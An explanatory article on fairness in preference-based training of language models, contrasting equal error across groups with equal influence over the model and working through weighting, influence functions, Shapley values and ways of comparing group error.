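# Equal error across groups and equal influence over the model

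## What do equal error and equal influence mean?

Equal error and equal influence are two standards for judging whether an AI model that learns from people's preferences treats groups equally. Equal error, or outcome parity, requires the model to predict every group's preferences equally well. Equal influence, or procedural parity, requires that every group, or every person, have the same say in what the model learns. The choice between them matters little when everyone wants roughly the same thing, but when groups want different things and one group is much larger, meeting one standard can mean failing the other. The issue arises mainly with language models, the systems behind chatbots, because a company usually trains one model for many people who disagree about what a good answer is.

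### How a model learns from preferences

Much of a chatbot's manner comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect preference data, meaning records of which of two or more outputs a person preferred, and use it to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs by how much people would like them. Finally, they tune the language model to produce outputs that score well. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on problems whose answers a program can check, but it is still the main way people's tastes shape the model.

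In an example record from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One output suggests an apology, an explanation and a new date. The other tells the student to use being busy as an excuse and adds that professors have to deal with it. The annotator, a person who compares outputs for the developer, picks the first. Few people would disagree with that choice, but many comparisons are less clear. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of such comparisons. Much of that disagreement is probably random noise, but some may come from people wanting different things, which is where groups start to matter.

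To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The probability that an output is preferred depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each output a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the better one 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Developers fit the scores by minimising the log loss, which for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 2.30 if it was 10%, so confident mistakes add the most loss. The standard code in Lambert takes the unweighted mean of this loss over comparisons.

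Nothing in that mean records who made which comparison. Suppose there are $N$ comparisons in all and group $g$ supplied $n_g$ of them. Collecting the terms of the sum by group gives

$$L = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N} L_g$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$'s comparisons. A group that supplies 80% of the data therefore has a weight of 0.8, whether or not anyone decided that it should. Stanford's *Whose?*, a chapter of an online textbook on learning from preferences, makes the same point about two groups: the first has an implicit weight of $n_A/(n_A + n_B)$.

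*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that predicting the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by their shares of the data, minimises the pooled loss. Suppose the majority supplies 80% of the data, and 90% of the majority but only 30% of the minority prefer output A to output B. The best pooled prediction is then $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3$, or 78%. This is exactly right for the pool, but 12 points too low for the majority and 48 points too high for the minority. The paper also proves a lower bound on the mismatch between the pooled reward model and the one that would suit a given group. The bound rises as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive.

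### The two standards

Group error is how badly a model predicts the preferences of one group's members on data not used for training. Equal error means that group error is the same for every group. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) defines a version for reward models, in which the chance of ranking the preferred output above the rejected one should not depend on the group. In practice, its method minimises the usual log loss while keeping the largest performance gap between any two groups within a limit, $\tau$. The paper notes that a limit of zero is often unattainable. Its groups are based on attributes such as sex or race, which may describe the user or somebody mentioned in the prompt. To compare equal error with equal influence, the groups must consist of the people whose preferences the model predicts.

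The simplest measure of a group's influence is its weight, the factor that multiplies the group's loss in the training objective. Finer measures include how far the trained model would move if the group's preferences changed slightly. All of these describe how training worked, so someone could in principle establish a group's influence without testing how well the model serves anybody. Group error is a property of the finished model, and one can measure it without knowing how the developers weighted the data.

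Equal error and equal influence can be studied separately. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 21 language models from 1,500 people. In one experiment, they let a sample of participants choose a model by average rating, then measured how well that model suited other people. In the American data, letting 100 white participants choose appeared to give better average results for the whole population than letting 100 representative participants choose, but worse results for non-white participants, who were left out of the choice.

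The two are also easy to confuse. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) calls it a procedural failure that in ordinary RLHF a preference's influence grows with its frequency in the data, but the paper measures accuracy by group. With one pooled reward model, accuracy ranged from 40.3% for the worst-served group to 56.2% for the best. With separate reward models for separate clusters of preferences, the gap fell from 15.9 points to 9.6. These results are about equal error and are weak evidence about influence, because the three simulated groups had 20 raters each and every rater judged a similar number of prompts. Although the paper labels one group the majority, by head count all three already had nearly the same weight in the pooled loss.

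The term "procedural fairness" adds to the confusion, because elsewhere in machine learning it usually concerns how a model reaches decisions about people, such as loan applicants, rather than who shaped the model. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean that a model should apply similar decision logic to similar people from two groups, and checks this by comparing how much each input feature contributed to the result. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) explains why this matters: two models can produce the same spread of predictions while judging groups by different criteria. In the experiments in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026), a standard measure of outcome fairness explained only about 6% of the variation in this kind of procedural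 disparity. That result does not carry over to equal influence, because it relates outcome fairness to a model's decision logic, not to who shaped the model.

### Predicting a preference and satisfying it

Group error, as defined above, measures how accurately a model predicts what a group wants. Accurate predictions don't guarantee that a chatbot's output will be what the group wants.

Suppose 80% of people prefer one output, 20% prefer another, and the reward model has these proportions exactly right. Developers now tune the language model for high reward, with a penalty for straying from the original model; the strength of the penalty is a number called $\beta$. Slocum and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, the odds of the majority's output are the original model's odds multiplied by $(0.8/0.2)^{1/\beta}$. Typical values of $\beta$ lie between 0.01 and 0.1. If the original model was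 indifferent and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds are $4^{10}$ to 1, or about a million to one. The tuned model gives the majority's output 99.9999% of the time, although the reward model contains an accurate record that a fifth of people want something else. (A real training run may stop short of the optimum, but this is the direction in which it goes.)

The original model can also suppress a preference. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes "preference collapse", in which an output that the original model almost never produces remains very rare after tuning, whatever the reward model predicts. If the original model favours output A over B by 99 to 1 and the reward model favours B by 4 to 1, the tuned model still produces A about 96% of the time with $\beta$ at 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it almost never produces A. Neither result matches the 80/20 split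 that the reward model predicts.

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert treats this as a case of a more general mismatch, in which developers train the reward model to classify preferences accurately but then rely on it to produce a good tuned model. Changing the tuning step can narrow the gap. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts, and at one setting their method produces outputs in proportion to people's preferences, though they found that it performed best somewhere between that setting and ordinary tuning. Even with exact proportionality, someone in the 20% would get the answer they prefer only one time in five.

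A developer could achieve equal error at the reward-model stage without the language model serving every group equally well. A reward model that receives the annotator's group as an input can learn each group's preferences separately and predict all of them well. But if the language model then has to behave the same way for everybody, some people still won't get the behaviour they prefer. Kirk and colleagues found that even the best single model for their American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the few models shown. Any claim that a system treats groups equally well should therefore specify whether it is about the reward model's predictions or the language model's behaviour.

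### One setting, two groups

A small example shows how the standards conflict. Suppose a chatbot has a single setting for the length of its answers, from 0 (as short as possible) to 1 (full detail). Eighty per cent of people want 0 and twenty per cent want 1. A group's error is the squared distance between the setting and what the group wants. The setting is both the model's guess about what people want and what they get, so a group's error measures both how inaccurate the guess is for that group and how dissatisfied the group is.

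If every person has the same weight, training picks the setting $m$ that minimises

$$0.8\,m^2 + 0.2\,(1 - m)^2$$

The slope of this expression is $1.6m - 0.4(1 - m)$, which is zero at $m = 0.2$. The majority's error is then $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and the minority's is $0.8^2 = 0.64$, sixteen times as large. If the groups have equal weight instead, the setting is 0.5 and both errors are 0.25. With a minority weight of $w$, the setting is $w$ and the majority and minority errors are $w^2$ and $(1-w)^2$, which are equal only when $w = 0.5$.

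Either rule could fairly be called "equal influence". One person, one weight treats individuals alike but leaves the groups with very unequal errors. One group, one weight treats the groups alike and equalizes their errors, but it counts each member of the minority four times as much as each member of the majority. The errors come out equal partly because both groups are unanimous, so neither has a noise floor, the error that would remain under even the best predictor because members disagree. The demand for equal influence doesn't determine a model until someone specifies whether the unit is the person or the group.

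Ordinary pooled training follows neither rule, because it weights every comparison equally and some people supply many more than others. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset with 3,603 annotators in five countries. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, or 67 comparisons, while the most active completed 249 conversations. If comparisons are proportional to conversations, a plain mean gives the most active annotator nearly ten times the weight of the median one. In the example, if each member of the majority supplies twice as many comparisons as each member of the minority, the minority's weight drops from a fifth to a ninth.

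| What counts equally | Minority's weight | Setting | Majority's error | Minority's error | Average error per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each comparison (majority twice as active) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| Each person | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Each group | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Counting persons gives the lowest average error because that average is what the rule minimises. Counting groups raises the average error by 0.09. Counting comparisons gives higher error than counting persons, both on average and for the minority, so it is hard to defend as a view about who deserves a say. The defence is statistical, since Stanford's chapter points out that equal weight per person makes the result noisier, because someone who gave very little data counts as much as someone who gave a lot. The chapter also considers weighting groups by their share of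 the population, which corrects for unequal participation but in effect still counts persons.

Developers make the same choice when they decide whom to ask. Kirk and colleagues recruited samples in Britain and the United States to match the census, so groups within each country appeared roughly in proportion to their size. For the rest of the world, they set quotas to represent each region similarly, whatever its population. Each design is reasonable, but a reward model fitted to all the data with a plain mean would weight groups roughly by population within Britain and the United States, and weight regions similarly elsewhere.

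Counting groups also requires someone to decide what the groups are. If the 80% in the example is split into two groups of 40%, say older and younger people, everyone's preferences stay the same, so both groups still want short answers. But with one weight per group, two thirds of the weight is now at 0, so the setting falls from 0.5 to 0.33, and the errors become 0.11 for the majority and 0.44 for the minority.

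## How is a group's influence over a model measured?

Weight is the part of a group's influence that a developer sets directly, but influence can also be measured by whether the training rule treats groups alike, how much data each group supplied, how hard its data pushes on the finished model, or what would happen if its data changed or disappeared. These measures give different results even in examples small enough to work out by hand, so a claim that two groups had equal influence means little without a stated measure.

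### Formal equality, share of data and weight

The weakest standard is formal equality, which requires that the model stay the same if two groups swap their data. Social choice theorists, who study rules for combining people's preferences, call this anonymity. Again, whether a rule meets the standard depends on whether the unit is the person or the group. In the answer-length example, where 80% of people want 0 and 20% want 1, giving each person one weight is formally equal between persons but not between groups, because the setting would change from 0.2 to 0.8 if everyone in the majority wanted 1 and everyone in the minority wanted 0. Giving each group one weight produces 0.5 in both cases.

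Formal equality has the advantage that a developer can check it by reading the rule, without any data. But it excludes little besides open favouritism. A rule that uses the longest setting anybody asked for meets the standard, and so does a rule that ignores everybody and always uses 0.3.

A group's share of the data is easy to count but can be a poor measure of its influence. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) studied a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs that crowdworkers had helped to write, one of whom contributed 35,000 examples. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict the worker's effect on the model's test performance. In another dataset, labelled by simple rules, rules that covered more examples did have more effect. Both models were simple, and the study measured effects on overall performance, not on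 whose preferences the model followed. Still, there is similar reason to doubt counts of preference data, because a thousand comparisons between a polite reply and an insult add little if every other group has already made the same choice.

A group's share of the data also averages over topics. People can rate only a tiny fraction of what a model might produce, a problem that *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) calls sparsity, so some outputs will have very few raters. A group with 1% of the data overall may have supplied all the data on a subject that only its members care about, in which case it more or less decides the outcome on that subject by itself.

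Developers can use weights to correct for unequal shares, for example by giving each person equal weight instead of each comparison. These weights describe the input to training, but the resulting model also depends on the loss function and on what the other groups want.

### Pull and responsiveness

A group's pull on the finished model, meaning the slope of its weighted loss where training stops, is a poor measure of its influence. Training adjusts the model's parameters (in the example, just the one setting) until the total loss stops falling, and at that point the two groups' slopes cancel. At the trained setting of 0.2, the slope is $1.6 \times 0.2 = 0.32$ for the majority and $-0.4 \times 0.8 = -0.32$ for the minority.

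Two groups always pull equally hard at the optimum, whatever their weights, because the optimum is where the slopes sum to zero. This equality has nothing to do with fairness. If the minority's weight were 0.01, the setting would be 0.01 and each group would pull with a force of about 0.02. Pull is roughly weight multiplied by dissatisfaction, and the minority's high dissatisfaction offsets its small weight. A strong pull from a small group is therefore mostly a sign that the group didn't get what it wanted.

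Responsiveness is a better measure of a group's influence. It is how far the model would move if the group's preferences changed slightly. If the majority wants $a$ and the minority wants $b$, the trained setting is $0.8a + 0.2b$, so the majority's responsiveness is 0.8 and the minority's is 0.2. If the majority's ideal rises from 0 to 0.1, the setting rises by 0.08, while the same change in the minority's ideal raises it by 0.02.

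The same holds for a reward model flexible enough to fit each comparison separately. Under the log loss, its best prediction is the weighted average of the groups' choice rates, so a ten-point change in the majority's rate moves the prediction by eight points and a ten-point change in the minority's moves it by two. A real reward model's prediction on one comparison also depends on what it learned from others, so its responsiveness to a group varies from prompt to prompt, and a single figure for the whole model is at best an average.

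Some researchers do treat equal pull as a fairness principle. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) studies the rule that picks the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's preferred point. It describes the rule as "one voter, one vote with a unit force", because each voter can be pictured pulling on the outcome with the same force, however far away they are, until the forces cancel. The rule is attractive because nobody gains extra pull by being extreme, whereas a single voter can move an average as far as they like. But equal pull doesn't bring equal responsiveness here either. If a voter's preferred point moves further away along the same line, the direction of the pull doesn't change, so the outcome doesn't either. If the point moves sideways, the outcome shifts, and it shifts more for voters who were already close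 to it.

### How the loss function distributes influence

Suppose three groups of equal weight want 0, 1 and 10 paragraphs of explanation. With squared loss, training picks the mean, 3.67, and each group has a responsiveness of one third. With absolute loss, where the error is the plain distance between the setting and what the group wants, training picks the median, 1. If the middle group's ideal moves to 1.1, the setting follows it all the way. If one of the outer groups shifts a little, nothing happens. All the local responsiveness belongs to the middle group, although both rules are formally equal and both use the same weights. (Minimising the largest error would give a third answer, 5.)

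Pull is even more misleading here than in the two-group case. Under absolute loss, the outer groups pull in opposite directions with a force of one third each. The middle group has no pull because it already has what it wants, yet it has all the responsiveness.

I don't think it follows that the median gives the outer groups no say.

If the group at 0 wanted 3 instead, the median would become 3, so the outer groups help to determine who is in the middle. Across all the positions the groups might have taken, each would be in the middle equally often. Measures of voting power are based on averaging over possible positions in this way. Anyone making a claim about responsiveness should therefore specify whether it concerns people's actual preferences or the ones they might have had.

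*Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) explicitly treats the choice of a loss function as a choice of voting rule. Its aim is to learn how a community of reviewers turns scores for criteria such as novelty and rigour into an overall recommendation. In its family of losses, $p$ governs how one reviewer's errors on different papers are combined, and $q$ governs how the reviewers' totals are combined. The paper proves that only $p = q = 1$, which amounts to taking medians, meets three conditions: the rule follows the reviewers when they all agree, it never ranks a paper below a clearly worse one, and no reviewer gains by misreporting. The proof assumes for simplicity that every reviewer reads every paper and that reviewers differ only in their overall recommendations.

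None of the three conditions requires the result to be equally responsive to every group, and the rule they lead to responds mainly to groups in the middle. Someone who wants a small change in any group's preferences to affect the result has a reason to prefer the mean, although it also lets extreme groups pull the result toward them. Developers who use the log loss have in effect chosen a mean, probably for statistical reasons and without thinking of it as a decision about influence.

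### Removing a group's data

Another approach is to retrain the model without a group's data and see how far it moves. In the answer-length example, removing the minority moves the setting by 0.2 and removing the majority moves it by 0.8, the same numbers as their responsiveness. That agreement is a coincidence of the two ideals being exactly 1 apart, and it disappears with three groups. (Under absolute loss, any setting between two remaining groups is equally good, so the table uses the midpoint.)

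| Loss and measure | Group at 0 | Group at 1 | Group at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss: pull | 2.44 | 1.78 | 4.22 |
| Squared loss: responsiveness | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Squared loss: shift if removed | 1.83 | 1.33 | 3.17 |
| Absolute loss: pull | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Absolute loss: responsiveness | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Absolute loss: shift if removed | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

Under squared loss, the group at 10 has the largest removal effect only because its preference is the most unusual. A group that wants the same thing as everyone else has no removal effect, even if it supplied most of the data. If two groups share a preference, removing one changes little because the other's data still reflects that preference.

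Removal effects are more useful for setting limits. Allouah and colleagues require that discarding any one voter change an output's score by at most a fixed amount $L$. Neither the mean nor the median guarantees this, because an output's only voter decides its score. Their modified median adds a penalty of $z^2/2L$ for a score of $z$, which keeps scores near zero until enough people have voted. If $L$ is 1 and a lone voter gives an output a 10, the output's score is 1.

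Retraining a large model once for every group is expensive, so researchers often estimate the effect with influence functions. For a training example $x_i$ and any quantity $f$ that depends on the trained parameters $\theta^*$, the influence is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(x_i) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i, \theta^*)$$

The last factor is the example's pull on the parameters. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is larger where the loss is flatter. The first factor converts the change in the parameters into a change in $f$. The result is the rate at which $f$ changes as the example's weight rises, and reversing its sign gives an estimate of the effect of removing the example. The estimate for a group is the sum of the values for its examples.

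The formula is based on pull, so it has the same weakness when the groups are large. In the answer-length example, $H$ is 2 and each group's pull is 0.32, so the estimated effect of removing either group is a shift of 0.16. The true shifts are 0.2 for the minority and 0.8 for the majority. More generally, if the groups together make up all the data and the training loss has no extra penalty terms, their estimated effects sum to zero, so the estimates for two groups are always equal in size. Estimating responsiveness instead requires replacing the group's pull with the rate at which that pull changes as the group's preferences change.

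The estimates work better for smaller groups. For each of five datasets, Koh and colleagues constructed 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and compared the estimates with the results of retraining. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99, but the estimates usually understated the effect. Another method, which uses the curvature of the remaining data, needs more computation but was much more accurate. In the answer-length example it is exact, giving $0.32/1.6 = 0.2$ and $0.32/0.4 = 0.8$.

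In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to a reward model built on Llama-3-8B, an open language model. Their $f$ was the loss on a small validation set, so a high score meant that a comparison had made the model worse at predicting that set. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in 15,000 comparisons to favour longer outputs, then used a validation set whose preferred outputs were helpful and short. The scores separated flipped from unflipped comparisons with an AUC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods. In the original data, without any flips, people checked the 100 highest-scoring comparisons and judged 47 of them mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random 100.

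These scores depend on who supplied the validation set. When Min and colleagues took the validation set from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62. If it contained only one group's comparisons, the scores would show how much every other group's data helps or hurts that group. That would be useful, but it measures a group's effect on somebody's error, which is different from its influence over what the model does.

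Min and colleagues also treat labellers whose choices differ from an expert's as needing correction, which is reasonable for some tasks. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: they can extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority of their own as representatives of the public. Influence counts as having a say only in the last case. If annotators are there to apply a developer's guidelines, a group with a distinctive influence may just have read the guidelines differently.

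With large neural networks, even the estimates for single examples are unreliable. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does, and that the effect of removing an example varies with randomness in retraining. They trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a given fact or grammatical pattern. The examples that influence functions picked out were relevant on average, but did not always contain the fact or pattern. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the real effects of removing or reweighting data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports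 their claims about influence. A developer could do this to claim that all groups had equal influence.

### Dividing the credit between groups

Removal ignores the possibility that one group stands in for another. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by averaging a group's effect over every combination of other groups it could join. With $N$ groups, the value for group $g$, in the form given by *Fast-DataShapley* (2025), is

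$$\phi_g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{S} \binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ v(S \cup \{g\}) - v(S) \right]$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of other groups and $v(S)$ is the quantity of interest in a model trained on the data from $S$. As *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions* (2025) notes, it is the only measure that meets four conditions. The values sum to the total, groups with interchangeable contributions get equal values, a group that never changes anything gets zero, and values for separate tasks add up.

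Suppose $v$ is the setting in the answer-length example, and the chatbot's setting before any training is 0. If the majority joins first, the setting stays at 0, and the minority then raises it to 0.2. If the minority joins first, it raises the setting to 1, and the majority then lowers it by 0.8. Averaging the two orders gives the minority a value of 0.6 and the majority a value of −0.4. By this measure the minority moved the model more, although its responsiveness is a quarter of the majority's. The main reason is that the chatbot happened to start at the setting the majority wanted. If it had started at 0.5, the values would be 0.35 for the minority and −0.65 for the majority.

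The values also depend on how we divide the data into groups. If we split the majority in the first case into two groups of 40%, the minority's value falls from 0.6 to 0.51, even though the data is the same. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) treats this as a weakness that people could exploit, and proposes computing a value for each data point and adding up the values within each group. A group's total then doesn't depend on how we divide the rest of the data.

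Data markets use Shapley values to decide how much to pay each supplier, so $v$ usually measures how useful the data is. This makes sense for payment, but a group whose preferences differ from those of the test population could get a negative value just for disagreeing. Shapley values are also hard to compute. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) notes that exact computation often takes exponential time. With ten groups there are 1,024 combinations, and in principle each needs its own model.

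### Training on one group's feedback at a time

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on different groups' feedback rather than relying on estimates. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to gender-related prompts, using five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. They then tuned seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Most of the experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

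Models tuned on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives', and the gap between models tuned on white and on Black participants' feedback was 0.046. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. These numbers measure the effect of replacing one group's feedback entirely with another's. Changing one group's share of a mixed dataset would presumably have a smaller effect.

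Technical choices often mattered more than the choice of group. Tuning on five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for the same ratings reduced to agree or disagree. The treatment of disagreement made a larger difference:

| How raters' disagreement was handled | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
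| Use one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

The gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote is 0.084, more than twice the gap between women's and men's feedback. Some of the 0.084 gap may come from the amount of data, since keeping all of the about three ratings per response leaves a larger training set. But averaging also leaves one rating per response, and it did almost as well as keeping them all. A majority vote gives the outvoted raters on each response no weight, so a developer who cleans the data this way has changed people's influence before choosing any weights. The training algorithm mattered too. When the researchers trained for both qualities at once, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered it by only 0.020.

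### People who use extreme scores

In the same study, men rated the same responses as 18% less toxic than women did. This might reflect a real difference in opinion or a different way of using the scale. A difference in opinion seems more likely, because men also saw less stereotyping but did not differ significantly from women on the other three qualities. In general, though, ratings alone can't separate the two explanations, and the distinction affects how much influence people have over the model.

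Allouah and colleagues give the example of peer reviewers, some of whom stick to "weak accept" and "weak reject" while others use the strongest verdicts freely. Suppose one person gives output A a 5 and output B a 1, while three others give A 2.5 and B 3.5. A wins on average, 3.125 to 2.875, although three of the four people prefer B. Asking people to compare outputs instead of scoring them removes this problem, since every choice counts once. A milder version remains, because a group whose members choose consistently moves the prediction further than one whose members waver. If half the population picks A 95% of the time and the other half picks B 60% of the time, the pooled prediction is that people pick A 67.5% of the time.

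Stretching everyone's scores to the same range fails when people rate different things. If one person has rated only good outputs and another only bad ones, stretching puts the worst of the good outputs at the bottom of the scale and the best of the bad ones at the top. Allouah and colleagues prove that even when everyone shares a preference, reasonable rules that rescale each person's scores separately can fail to recover it. A working method has to use other people's scores to set the common scale.

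Even when everyone has rated everything, we still have to decide what to equalise. Philosophers face the same problem in work on moral uncertainty, which asks how someone should act when unsure which moral theory is right. One proposal is to weight each theory's verdict by how likely the theory is to be true, but theories use different scales of value, and a theory on which everything is enormously important would outweigh the rest. In *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) propose a "principle of equal say", under which equally likely theories should have equal influence over the decision. They intend their arguments to apply to comparisons between people as well.

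They argue that equal say means giving every theory's scores the same variance, the average squared distance from the mean. A theory that scored all options equally would have no effect on any decision, so they measure a theory's say by how far its scores are from being uniform. With the ordinary notion of distance, this measure is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Other notions of distance lead to other rules, including equal ranges. They argue against equal ranges with the case of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lying. The worst case under her utilitarianism is ten billion lives of agony. Equal ranges make a lie as bad as that worst case, so she is not allowed to lie to a murderer to save her family.

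The choice between range and variance can change which output wins. Suppose Ann and Ben rate ten outputs from 0 to 1. Ann gives five outputs 1 and the other five 0. Ben gives one output 1, another 0, and the other eight 0.5. Both ranges are 1, but Ann's standard deviation is 0.5 and Ben's is about 0.22. Suppose also that Ann scores Ben's favourite at 0, and the alternative is an output that she scores at 1 and Ben scores at 0.5. If scores are divided by range, choosing Ben's favourite loses Ann 1 and gains Ben 0.5, so the alternative wins. If they are divided by standard deviation, Ann loses 2 and Ben gains about 2.24, so Ben's favourite wins.

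Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider the objection that we owe fairness to people, not to theories, and that if a theory regards a decision as unimportant, we should represent it that way. The first part of the objection no longer applies when the scores belong to people, but the second becomes more serious. Someone who barely cares which output they get will give the outputs similar scores, and equalising variance inflates the small differences until they count as much as those of someone who cares a great deal. This is right if the small differences reflect cautious use of the scale, but wrong if they reflect mild preferences.

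Stuart Armstrong, who worked with the three philosophers on the problem, writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed". He notes that no method of this kind is independent of irrelevant alternatives unless it lets one party decide. If the method uses variance, adding outputs that Ann feels strongly about raises her variance and shrinks her scores for everything else, so whoever chooses the outputs that people rate affects how much each person counts.

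## How is error compared across groups, and how unequal is it?

Claims about equal error need to be as precise as claims about equal influence. Groups can have equal error by one measure and very unequal error by another, depending on how we score a wrong prediction, whether we allow for disagreement within each group, and how we combine the groups' errors into one number.

### Accuracy and log loss

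Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the output that the person chose. Log loss also depends on how confident the model was. Suppose 70% of a group prefers output A to output B. A model that puts the chance of A at 55% and one that puts it at 95% both have an accuracy of 70%, because both score A higher. Their average log losses are 0.66 and 0.93, and the best possible is 0.61. Two groups can therefore have equal accuracy while the model is badly overconfident about one of them.

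In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) took a reward model trained on PRISM, the ratings that Kirk and colleagues collected, and corrected its scores for how each person uses the 0–100 scale. The correction fits a slope and an offset for each person, and pulls both toward the average if the person gave few ratings. The typical error in predicting a person's scores fell by 8.6%, and the log loss on pairs of outputs fell by 5.7%. Accuracy stayed at 68.3%, because rescaling one person's scores almost never changes their order. An audit based on accuracy would have missed that the correction helped 72% of people and hurt 28%.

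### Combining several groups' errors

The simplest summaries are the largest gap, meaning the highest group error minus the lowest, and the error of the worst-served group. Both ignore every group in between. The standard deviation takes all groups into account, and so does the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. For $k$ groups with errors $E_1, \dots, E_k$ and average error $\bar{E}$, it is

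$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |E_i - E_j|}{2k^2 \bar{E}}$$

This is 0 when all the errors are equal, and it approaches 1 if one group out of very many has all the error.

Suppose two models each have an average error of 25% over four groups. Model 1 has errors of 20%, 20%, 20% and 40%. Model 2 has errors of 16%, 16%, 34% and 34%.

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | More equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 20 points | 18 points | Model 2 |
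| Worst group's error | 40% | 34% | Model 2 |
| Standard deviation | 8.7 points | 9.0 points | Model 1 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.15 | 0.18 | Model 1 |

Model 1 fails one group badly, and Model 2 fails two groups somewhat less badly. Choosing a measure to compare them is a judgment about fairness, because the measure determines which model counts as worse.

The worst group's error can fall while the groups become less equal, so it isn't strictly a measure of equality. If two groups' errors go from 30% each to 10% and 25%, both groups are better off, but the gap between them rises from 0 to 15 points. A developer who looked only at the gap would reject this improvement.

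A different problem with the Gini coefficient is that it depends on whether we count wrong answers or right ones, because it divides by the average. A model with error rates of 2% and 6% on two groups has a Gini coefficient of 0.25, and a model with error rates of 30% and 40% has one of 0.07, so the second looks more equal. If we use accuracies instead, the coefficients are 0.01 and 0.04, and the first looks more equal.

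### The noise floor

All of these measures can be misleading if some groups are inherently harder to predict. If 90% of one group and 60% of another prefer output A, the best single guess is wrong for 10% of the first group and 40% of the second. Nothing can lower the second group's error without more information, so the only way to equalise raw error is to make the model worse for the first group, which is known as levelling down. Excess error, the error above the lowest achievable level, is zero for both groups under the best guess, which seems a better description of a model that is already as accurate as it can be.

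Equal raw error can also hide a failure. Suppose one group splits 60/40 on every comparison and the model always picks the more popular output. A second group is unanimous on every comparison, but the model picks the wrong output 40% of the time. Both groups have an error of 40%, but only the second group's is avoidable.

Part of the minimum error comes from people answering inconsistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge 75 pairs of chatbot responses again, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. If the two answers are independent draws from a stable preference, even a perfect model of each person would be wrong 20% to 32% of the time. The error would be 20% if every comparison was equally uncertain, and 32% if people were sure about some comparisons and chose at random on the rest.

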